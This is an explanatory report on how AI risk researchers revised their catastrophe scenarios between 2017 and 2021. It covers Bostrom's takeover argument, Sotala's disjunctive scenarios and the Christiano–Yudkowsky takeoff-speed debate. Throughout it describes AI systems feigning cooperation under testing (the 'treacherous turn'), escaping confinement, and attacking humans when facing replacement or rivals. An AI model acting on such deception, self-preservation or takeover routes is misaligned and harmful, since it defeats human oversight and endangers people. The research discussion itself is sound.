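# From one AI takeover to gradual, many-sided catastrophe: how AI risk researchers revised their scenarios, 2017 to 2021

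## The 2014 takeover argument and its decisive advantage premise

Researchers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence study how AI systems could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. The field was small in the early 2010s, and much of its work appeared on blogs and web forums. Its best-known book was *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom argued that the first machine far more intelligent than humans might well be able to take over the world, and that a plausible default result was the loss of everything humans value. Between 2017 and 2021, some researchers who shared his worry proposed other routes to disaster, with slower progress, many AI systems instead of one, or economies that drift out of human control. Most of their proposals keep some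 parts of Bostrom's argument and drop others.

### The jump in capability

Bostrom's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity is the takeoff. When the takeoff will begin is a separate matter, and he claimed no precision about it. He sorted takeoffs by the clock. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A moderate one lasts months or years. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough for treaties, new institutions and a good deal of trial and error. (Paul Christiano, a central figure in the later revision, defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output instead, and a takeoff that is slow on his measure may be only moderate on Bostrom's.)

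To estimate the speed, Bostrom used a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall around the human level. Once the software existed, its owners could run many copies of it on existing computers, a situation he called a hardware overhang. A system that read with human understanding at machine speed could also absorb a large library in weeks. Meanwhile, optimization power would rise, first because a promising project would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would do the work itself. Past a point that Bostrom named the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

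In his example, outside effort stays constant at *c* and the system's intelligence *I* doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software improvement combined. Constant effort yields exponential growth only if each gain makes the next one easier, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*, and the growth equation is d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. If the system then puts all its intelligence into improving itself, total effort becomes *c* + *I*, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Starting from the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, the system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

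Bostrom offered this as an illustration and noted that physical limits would intervene. The result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same feedback gives exponential growth, with a doubling time that may be very short but does not shrink. He admitted that nobody knew the true shape of the curve. He concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but looked less likely than a fast or moderate one.

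### A lead that rivals cannot close

Speed mattered to Bostrom because it affects how far the leading project is ahead of the next. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for complete world domination, and asked whether one project would get it.

His evidence on the gaps between competing projects came from the Cold War. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the fission bomb and human spaceflight, the laggard trailed by between one and 60 months. Lags of that size are longer than a fast takeoff, so the leader would almost certainly finish before the runner-up began. A slow takeoff would last longer than the lags, and several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

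In Bostrom's moderate scenario, takeoff lasts a year and a rival is six months behind the leader. The leader needs nine months to reach the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes at month 12, while the rival does not reach even the crossover until month 15. During those three months the leader has no rival of comparable strength and can disable the competition. Bostrom's argument therefore requires progress to speed up sharply enough near the end to turn an ordinary head start into an overwhelming one, but it does not strictly require a takeoff of hours or days.

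Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, had already made the military version of this point. Shulman (2011) argued that a state that starts an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals may end up many technological generations ahead of them. He thought such a lead was far more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let a state safely disarm nuclear-armed opponents.

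Bostrom recognised that a leader's advantage can shrink when competitors copy its ideas or when governments expropriate or break up dominant firms. But he thought an AI system would suffer less from leaks than a human organisation does, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no disgruntled employees who could defect.

Within months of the book's publication, readers were discussing how large the jump would have to be. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, ran an online reading group on the book. In the session *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than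 the world's militaries. He also thought it more likely that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start plundering the world. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly turned out to be the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. He concluded that very fast change could well give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace added that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving at a similar pace.

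### Wrong goals and the treacherous turn

An actor able to dominate the world might choose not to. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to impose a world government, although some prominent intellectuals urged a first strike or the threat of one. Bostrom thought such restraint was likely because people usually do not want to risk everything for more power, they cannot foresee how a conquest will turn out, conspirators have to fear one another, and war is very expensive. A superintelligent AI acting as one agent might have none of these reasons to hold back. It could then form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This outcome is called unipolar, as opposed to a multipolar outcome, in which several actors of comparable power shape the future.

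A singleton need not be bad, and Bostrom mentions a world democracy as one form it could take. The danger of an AI singleton lies in its goals. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that a pointless goal such as calculating the digits of pi is much easier to program than human flourishing. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones (the instrumental convergence thesis), because surviving, keeping their goals intact and gathering resources help with nearly any aim. Such an agent could therefore have reason to kill humans, who might try to switch it off and whose atoms it could use for other purposes.

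Later writers would say that this system lacks intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or body it serves wants. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and a misaligned one can be extremely competent, because the definition covers only what the system is trying to do.

Bostrom used the "treacherous turn" to explain why an AI system's builders might not notice the danger. The system behaves well while it is weak and turns on humans once it can win. The obvious safety test, keeping the system in a closed environment and releasing it only if it proves cooperative, cannot distinguish a friendly system from a hostile one, because a hostile system that wants to get out would also cooperate under observation. In Bostrom's story, years of experience make the problem worse. As software improves, driverless vehicles have fewer accidents and military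 robots hit fewer civilians, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. That makes them more likely to trust a far more capable system when it passes its tests with excellent marks.

The turn can happen even if the AI did not plan it from the start. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years, its best method is to be helpful and earn money. It then becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it goes ahead, and if not, it may hide the idea until it has one.

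In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a program improves itself to superintelligence and then prepares in secret. It persuades or hacks its way out of confinement, makes money online and finds people to carry out physical tasks for it. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it may attack humans directly with weapons it has designed, or destroy their habitat as a side effect of building over the planet. Bostrom warned readers not to focus on these details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human author could.

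### Which steps depend on the jump

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about agents with goals, and they are true or false regardless of how fast AI progresses. Speed matters for the premise that one system will gain a decisive lead. Bostrom himself wrote that takeoff speed matters mainly because a fast or moderate takeoff makes it likely that one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without a sudden jump in capability, several systems of similar strength may well arrive together, and then no single system's goals would determine the future. A singleton would not form, or at least it would have to form later and in some other way.

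The treacherous turn depends only partly on a sudden jump in capability. An AI with bad goals has a motive to feign good behaviour whenever humans can still punish it, whether that period lasts days or decades. The jump explains why the first attempt at a takeover would succeed. If capability leaps from harmless to overwhelming in a week, no weaker system has had time to try something similar and fail. If it grows over many years, some systems will probably misjudge their strength and act too early, and people can learn from those failures. Bostrom's remark that humanity "will only get one chance" is therefore much more convincing if the jump is sudden. Tom Adamczewski, in a later reading of the book, also put great weight on this jump.

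### Doubts before 2017

People who took Bostrom's argument seriously had never fully agreed that AI capability would jump suddenly. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose ideas Bostrom draws on repeatedly. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project could improve itself past the rest of the world in a short time. Hanson expected gains to spread across many firms and systems, as they had in earlier economic transitions. Bostrom gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, with sections on wages, unemployment and life in an "algorithmic economy", and on whether a singleton might still form after the transition. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, asked which takeoff speed would be preferable. They argued that a slow takeoff would give safety researchers a clearer view of the systems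 they had to make safe and might bring in hundreds of times more work on the problem. They also thought it more likely to end in a multipolar world, because commercial developers would license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. Such a world is less exposed to a treacherous turn, or to any other single point of failure, though they were not sure that it would be better overall. Even so, they advised researchers to concentrate their technical work on fast takeoffs, where early work would matter most.

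### Two advantages in one definition

Bostrom's definition sets a demanding standard, complete world domination, which combines two conditions. The first is an advantage over rivals, meaning that a single AI system or project can defeat every other actor, including other AI systems and projects. The second is an advantage over humanity, meaning that AI systems, singly or together, can do things that humans can no longer stop or reverse. Bostrom also built both conditions into his notion of a "superpower", a skill in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of global civilisation combined, so two agents cannot have the same superpower at once.

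Either of the two conditions can hold without the other. If ten companies each ran an AI system, and none of the systems could beat the other nine, no one would have a decisive strategic advantage. Yet humanity would still have lost control if the ten systems together ran the factories, the armies and the banks, and humans could no longer take these back. Conversely, a government with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could defeat every other actor, but its officials could still switch the machine off. Bostrom's catastrophe requires the AI to escape their control as well, and he said explicitly that a superintelligence might assert itself against the project that built it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* also distinguishes domination from the threat of destruction, and notes that domination may be much harder to achieve because it may require safety from every existing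 or future attack.

Four questions make it possible to compare the later proposals with Bostrom's and with one another:

- Who holds the advantage?
- Over whom?
- How does the holder acquire it: through a jump in capability, a lead over competitors, delegation by humans, or competition that selects for systems good at gaining power?
- Can humans still reverse it?

The questions are this report's own framework, not one that researchers used at the time. The first is less trivial than it looks, because the term "decisive strategic advantage" now covers very different holders. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, for instance, applies it to the United States, as a state that might gain such an advantage through AI.

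In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a jump in capability puts one AI system in the lead and gives it a decisive advantage over all its rivals and humanity. Once it strikes, humans cannot undo the result. Their last real chance to prevent this may come much earlier, while the system is still passing its tests and nobody sees a reason to stop it. Later writers call such a moment the point of no return.

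## Sotala on catastrophes short of world domination, 2018

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage, complete world domination, excludes some disastrous outcomes. An AI system that destroyed most of humanity and perished in the same attack would not meet it, because the system would never have dominated anything. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher whose work on the subject was funded by the Foundational Research Institute, used this case to argue for a lower standard in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter in a 2018 volume edited by Roman Yampolskiy (some bibliographies give 2019). A Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, appeared in 2024.

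The chapter grew out of blog posts from 2016. Critics had complained that the takeover argument needs a chain of events in which the AI system escapes, becomes powerful enough to take over, and does it all quickly and unnoticed. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala answered that several pathways lead to disaster and that any one of them could be enough. An argument that needs only A or B or C is disjunctive, while one that needs A and B and C is conjunctive.

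As Sotala notes, the case for AI risk usually joins a claim about capability (AI could become able to do great harm) to a claim about values (it might act on values that conflict with humanity's). Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had drawn the two claims as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. In their tree, catastrophe requires both an AI with a decisive strategic advantage and unsafe actions by that AI. Sotala mapped only the claim about capability, looking for more ways it could come true.

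### The lower bar

Sotala calls the lower level a major strategic advantage, one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society." A risk is catastrophic in this sense if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and, in examples Bales (2025) takes from Toby Ord, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopian dictatorship. But the smaller disaster can lead to the larger one. Even if people shut the first AI system down, mass deaths would strain institutions and make long-term planning harder, and a second AI project might then fail even more badly.

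Sotala thinks it is reasonable in many ways for safety researchers to plan only for an AI system that could take over the world, since a defence that works against it should also work against a weaker one. But he worries that people who find world domination far-fetched will dismiss the whole analysis, and that some defences may prevent domination without preventing mass death. For instance, an army that could defeat any AI system in a war would not help against a plague that the system had already released.

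Sotala concludes that AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. The definitions already imply that a major advantage is at least as likely, because a system able to dominate the world could presumably also kill ten million people. His claim that it is much more likely goes further, and the chapter gives no numbers for it.

### When an AI system would turn on humans

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI system waits until it can win. Sotala asks when attacking would be rational for it, and uses a simple model from Shulman. If *P* is the system's chance of success and *EU* is how well it expects its own goals to fare, it attacks when

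*P* × *EU*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *EU*(failure) > *EU*(cooperation).

Rearranged, the condition is that *P* exceeds

[*EU*(cooperation) − *EU*(failure)] / [*EU*(success) − *EU*(failure)].

Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, cooperation 60 and failure nothing. It then attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it learns that its developers are about to replace it, cooperation may be worth only 5, and a 6% chance is enough, even though the system has not become any stronger.

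Several other factors affect the threshold. A system that only wants to calculate digits of pi loses nothing if humans die, while one that values the happiness of people now alive needs a gentler plan, which probably takes more skill. A system that runs on electricity from human power plants has reason to spare them, unless it can build its own. Retaliation matters less to a system that can hide, has human allies, or controls an organisation that nobody can attack without enormous collateral damage. It might even expect the retaliation to fall on stronger AI systems instead. An AI system with only a major advantage could also threaten limited damage to extort resources, without attempting conquest.

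Rival AI systems lower the threshold further. Sotala's February 2018 summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes two systems that could each win if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance after another year, but there is a 90% probability that a rival will strike within that year. Waiting gives it a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala calls the resulting scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak systems defect and some do catastrophic damage before humans contain them.

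Under rivalry, even a system that judges its strength correctly may attack too early, so people could well see failed attacks before a successful one. These would serve as warnings but do great harm. The argument depends on systems pursuing goals and weighing odds, and Sotala concedes that an irrational system might attack when it should not, or hold back when it should attack.

### Routes to capability

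Sotala gives three ways in which a single AI system could quickly surpass humanity. One is Bostrom's hardware overhang, in which existing computers can immediately run many copies of new software. Sotala adds that the overhang can appear after the first AI system is running, because programmers often reduce the computing power a new method needs soon after they get it working. In 2015, for example, researchers used specialised graphics chips to train a system to play Atari games. A year later, another method got better results on an ordinary processor with less training time.

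In a speed explosion, AI systems design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner. If each generation thinks twice as fast as the last and the first redesign takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series four years. Physical limits would eventually stop it. Human labour also limits the pace until machines run most of the chip-making process.

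An intelligence explosion improves the quality of thought, as each AI system designs a smarter one. Sotala accepts that the world may be too unpredictable for any mind to plan a conquest in advance, but he doubts this would protect anyone. Expert game players can't calculate a winning strategy from the first move either, but they still beat novices because they adapt better as they play.

Collective takeoff does not require a single dominant system. Sotala starts from an observation by Magnus Vinding and Robin Hanson that much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from access to other people's knowledge and resources. An AI system would therefore do best to specialise and trade, as a person does. But J. Storrs Hall had pointed out in 2008 that AI systems that think faster than humans would rather trade with each other. Hall suggested that an AI economy could grow from the equivalent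 of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion within a decade. The AI systems could then together gain a decisive advantage over humanity, although none of them could do so alone. Richard Ngo later discussed a similar possibility in an argument on which Sotala commented.

Hall's figures imply that the AI economy doubles about every seven months for ten years, far faster than any national economy has grown. So this route still relies on explosive growth, though in a community instead of inside one machine. But Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, suspects that the difference between a group of AI systems that share all their information and a single system with many parts is one of degree.

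Humans could also hand over power gradually. Firms automate work to cut costs and improve quality. Sotala argues that a mind custom-built to run a particular business could outperform human managers, partly because it would be free of office politics. Systems that begin with narrow tasks would gain responsibilities with each upgrade, until they controlled large parts of society without having to fight for it.

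### A decisive advantage without a hard takeoff

Another route requires only that an AI system be good enough at one dangerous skill. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, April 2016) describes a system that is better at biological warfare than the world is at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over what humans have abandoned. In such a case, it may not matter how far intelligence can rise above the human level. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill may be enough.

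Sotala's premise about attack comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. Schneier also says that society mostly wins anyway, because criminals cannot do enough damage to bring it down. It is unclear whether that will stay true as the technology improves.

The post also qualifies its argument, because a system can profit from destroying civilisation only if it can rebuild afterwards, which takes many more skills than releasing a plague. A reader, Vadim Kosoy, replied that this obstacle shrinks as human infrastructure becomes more automated. Even so, a small edge in one skill is more useful for gaining a major advantage than a decisive one. The 2018 chapter names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as "crucial capabilities", and presents them chiefly as a route to a major advantage. As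 evidence that mass killing does not require superhuman intelligence, Sotala cites the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, and a Soviet programme that could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the values of the people in charge kept these weapons from being used.

### How AI systems get free, and how many there are

A capable AI system is harmless if it cannot act on the world. In Bostrom's story the system escapes, but Sotala thinks people may let it out for profit, to commit a crime, because they believe it has moral rights, because they trust it, or because they are losing a war or dying and have nothing left to lose. He writes most about competition. Armed forces were already planning to have human operators supervise weapons instead of giving each order, because air combat was reaching the limits of human reaction time. Established firms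 have much to lose from a malfunction, but a start-up could give an AI system some money and a company to run, and would risk only that money. If such companies did well, their older competitors would have to do the same.

A system can also take control while still confined. Officially it only gives advice, but its advice has always been good, and no manager wants to risk their job by going against it.

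Sotala counts any group of copies with the same goals as one AI. He expects a lone AI only if the first one wins very quickly or if one developer keeps a long lead. He doubts that such a lead would last more than a few years under competition, though scarce computing power, a secret insight or strict regulation might prolong it.

Having several AI systems helps humans only if enough of them share human values and can help with defence. Otherwise, people are likely to be harmed in conflicts between the systems. Every additional project is also another chance for containment to fail. If twenty projects each had an independent 95% chance of containing their system, the chance that all twenty would succeed would be only about 36%.

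Sotala combines these choices into four sample scenarios:

| Scenario | Advantage | Strength at which AI turns on humans | Source of capability | Route to autonomy | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
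| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but in control | One |

In the last of these, Google follows a strategy AI's advice until the company is the dominant world power. The gradual takeover fits the label "major" less well. The AI systems end up making all the decisions, which is much worse than the label suggests, yet possibly nobody has died. Sotala measures the lower level by possible deaths, so his two levels have no clear place for a peaceful and permanent loss of control.

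### What a list of routes can prove

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs several conditions is at most as probable as any one of them, while a disjunctive risk, which has several sufficient causes, is at least as probable as each cause. If five independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 5%, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves about 23% for at least one. If either all five happen or none do, the chance of disaster is 5%.

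Sotala's routes are not independent. He says that a hardware overhang can contribute to a speed explosion, which can contribute to an intelligence explosion, and that a system which has gained power gradually might then make a sudden jump. Most of the routes also require the claim about values to be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems have dangerous goals, and that if they do, each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance of occurring. Each route then has an overall probability of 5%, but the probability that at least one occurs is 9.7%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 10%.

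A list of routes can therefore show that refuting one does not refute the whole case. In the independent example, ruling out one route lowers the total only from 23% to about 19%. But the list does not give the probability of any route, and neither do longer lists such as Wei Dai's in *The main sources of AI risk*. Each route also has necessary steps. If a route has four, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is about 6%.

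A reader made a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. The reader argued that real software crashes, corrupts its databases and gets stuck, so an AI system would need a lot of luck to get through its first escape attempt without an ordinary engineering failure. The reader also complained that Sotala's scenarios left out everything people would do in response, like a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws one punch and then freezes. Sotala replied that one has to work out what would happen without intervention before one can see where to intervene. He also asked whether the reader was assuming that only one AI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not take control from inside its box.

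The second reply answers the point about crashes well, since many systems would get many attempts. The first justifies using the map to plan defences, but it is also an admission that the map is not a forecast. A forecast would have to include the defences and their chances of failure. Barrett and Baum's fault trees allow for this, according to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, because they combine ways of failing with failures of protection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still finds a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe.

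### Who holds the advantage, and can humans take it back?

Bostrom's scenario has one holder of the advantage, while Sotala allows for a single AI system, several competing ones or a whole trading community. In every case, the AI systems have the advantage over humanity. An advantage over rivals is necessary only if one system is to rule the world, and in the wars of the desperate AIs, the systems attack because they lack one. A holder may gain its power through a jump in capability, skill in one kind of attack, trade with other AI systems, or delegation by humans under competitive pressure.

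Whether humans can reverse the outcome depends on how it comes about. They may well contain an AI system that has only a major advantage, but not before millions have died. In the gradual takeover, they could in principle withdraw the systems' powers at any stage, but doing so becomes more disruptive as society comes to depend on them, and Sotala does not say when it would be too late.

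## The case for slow takeoff and the reply to it, 2018 to 2021

One of the routes in Sotala's chapter needs no dominant AI system, but it still needs an AI economy that doubles every few months. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether growth would jump to that pace. He shared the worry about superintelligent AI but disagreed with the usual takeover story, mainly about the years just before such AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argued that weaker AI will already have transformed the world economy by the time anyone can build a system powerful enough to take over the world.

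### A definition in growth rates

Christiano made a forecast that could one day be checked against economic statistics. He predicted that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first completes a doubling within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

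Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, reaching about 2.06 times its starting level. If it then doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff was slow in Christiano's sense. If growth instead stays near 3% until the year in which output doubles, the takeoff was fast. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every one-year doubling would also be part of a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

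Five years from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles annually is not slow by everyday standards. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo pointed out that Christiano's scenario is much faster than any mainstream view, and he wanted to classify both sides of the dispute as "fast takeoff". The blogger Scott Alexander, writing later about a model by Tom Davidson, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the one beside it but nobody would want to ski down. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

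Christiano also claimed that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, the economy looks normal until shortly before that date in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one AI has already doubled it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the date is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so on their view AI's big effects may come later too. Both claims are correct, because Christiano counts back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forward from the present.

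Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Christiano thought that a slow takeoff would give safety researchers more to learn from than a fast one. Policymakers would also see that something enormous was happening. But the most dangerous systems would arrive in a world already in turmoil, and Christiano warned that people could easily fail to prepare in the few years they would have. One of Alexander's readers found a slow takeoff more frightening than a fast one, because nobody could assume that the strategic situation would stay the same long enough to carry out a plan.

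### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this AI would itself transform the world. It would produce growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would.

Investment makes the second step plausible. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. A competitor could also have spent less, earlier, on an AI that gave it a large military advantage, and then used this advantage to take the slower developer's property. This argument bears on Bostrom's premise because a leader can only leap from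 parity to domination if everyone else has passed up the profitable steps in between.

Christiano argued for slow takeoff but still gave a fast one about a one in three chance, according to Alexander's account of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, first by commenting on the essay passage by passage and then by arguing with Christiano in a chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the exchange that November. Yudkowsky accepted the first step of the argument. He expected that people would always be able to find some precursor in hindsight, but he thought it might be the wrong kind. He saw no reason for design to translate smoothly into cognitive ability, or for cognitive ability to translate smoothly into effects in the world. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas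 and 10% of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% more slowly.

He also thought the investment argument assumed a solution to the hardest problem, which was getting an AI to do what its owners want. Without that solution, the owners of the cheaper, earlier AI can't earn the huge profits the argument predicts. They may have to hold the AI back, or it may be the one that kills everybody. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the decisive advantage goes to a system that has improved itself and developed molecular-scale manufacturing, and the technology of six months earlier would not have given anyone 95% of that advantage.

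Christiano replied that jumps happen in neglected fields. When a large laboratory takes on a problem that individual programmers had worked on, as DeepMind did with the board game Go, performance rises steeply because the easy gains are still there. He expected such jumps to stop once an industry had invested trillions of dollars, because someone would already have taken the easy gains. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

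### How often technologies jump

If most technologies advance in small steps, AI probably will too, unless something about it is unusual. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, tried to establish how common jumps are and whether AI is different. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, published on the same day as Christiano's essay, Grace (2018) explained that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She thought someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but that it was less likely that way.

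AI Impacts' review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The group measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. If a score has risen by two points a year and a new system raises it by 30, the jump represents 15 years of progress. The researchers used their judgement to extrapolate the earlier trend. In computer chess, for instance, they counted a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

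AI Impacts found that jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate were rare on measures that people had been trying to improve. At the time it had verified around five, and its search was unfinished. The researchers then considered eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, and none persuaded them. One argument was that software is easy to copy, so once a single human-level system exists, its owners can soon run a huge number. The researchers replied that audio player software is also easy to copy, but a new player only replaces slightly worse ones on machines that people already own. Copying can enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

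In 2020 the group reported on a much larger search, which had found ten events that each equaled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate on at least one interesting measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Large jumps therefore do happen, and the first nuclear weapons are the best-known example. But the figures do not give a reliable base rate, because the researchers searched where people suspected jumps.

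They also tested Christiano's definition against economic history, asking whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Their clearest candidate was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when any estimate of world output is very rough. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard. This is somewhat reassuring, but there have been only a couple of great accelerations to generalise from.

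The method also has an important gap here, because AI Impacts set aside cases in which a measure rises from zero. Measured by the number of scooters, for example, the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress. Yudkowsky's catastrophe is such a case, because no earlier AI will have taken over. The group answered that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure that people already track, such as how well an actor can turn resources into profit. That works for abilities that somebody sells, but less well for an ability that the system has reason to hide.

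### What chimpanzees show

The strongest historical example for a jump in AI capability comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago and the biological differences are small, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a modest change to a brain can produce such a large gain in ability, a modest change to an AI system might too.

Christiano replied that natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for doing well as chimpanzees, which depended very little on skill at science or at passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them far better at technology could therefore go unused for a very long time. Once selection happened to favor these skills, they improved quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they will adopt such changes as soon as they can find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and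 better products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because its management had overlooked something obvious.

Yudkowsky partly granted the difference. He agreed that developers optimise for generality and that one should expect a somewhat different curve. But he took the human case as evidence about what kinds of minds are possible. Selection for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals had produced, with few new genes, a brain that could also master physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He inferred that some small change in design can bring a great many abilities at once. He thought Christiano's view required AI developers to miss this change while finding something else that was general enough to double the economy in four years but not to build a better AI.

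Ngo more directly challenged the premise that developers will not repeat evolution's oversight. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain by learning from their ancestors' discoveries if nobody had ever seen an animal do this. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

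Culture may also become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected length of a chain of copies is proportional to 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore double how long a discovery survives, so the human jump depends less on evolution having neglected anything. Ngo credits the underlying experiments to Lewis and Laland.

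His other worry was specific to machine learning. Developers set a training goal, but they poorly understand how the optimisation process works out the details. They might want a generally useful system but train it on whatever tasks are easiest to measure, much as evolution selected for something other than scientific ability. An important insight may also have a much larger effect if it comes late, when computing power is very cheap. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

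Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the example deserves little weight. But he noticed that it could count against Christiano's position even if progress is steady. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period are scaled to the length of the history of AI research, seven million years come to about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling. Alexander called the comparison forced, and it is, since nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

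### Missing insights and self-improvement

A jump could also come from what Christiano calls a secret sauce, a single discovery that turns limited AI into AI that can learn almost anything. He found little historical support for this. Past AI applications had depended relatively little on single insights, and he asked his opponents for their best examples of technologies that had depended on one. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2's secret was partly that only DeepMind knew how to combine many existing methods.

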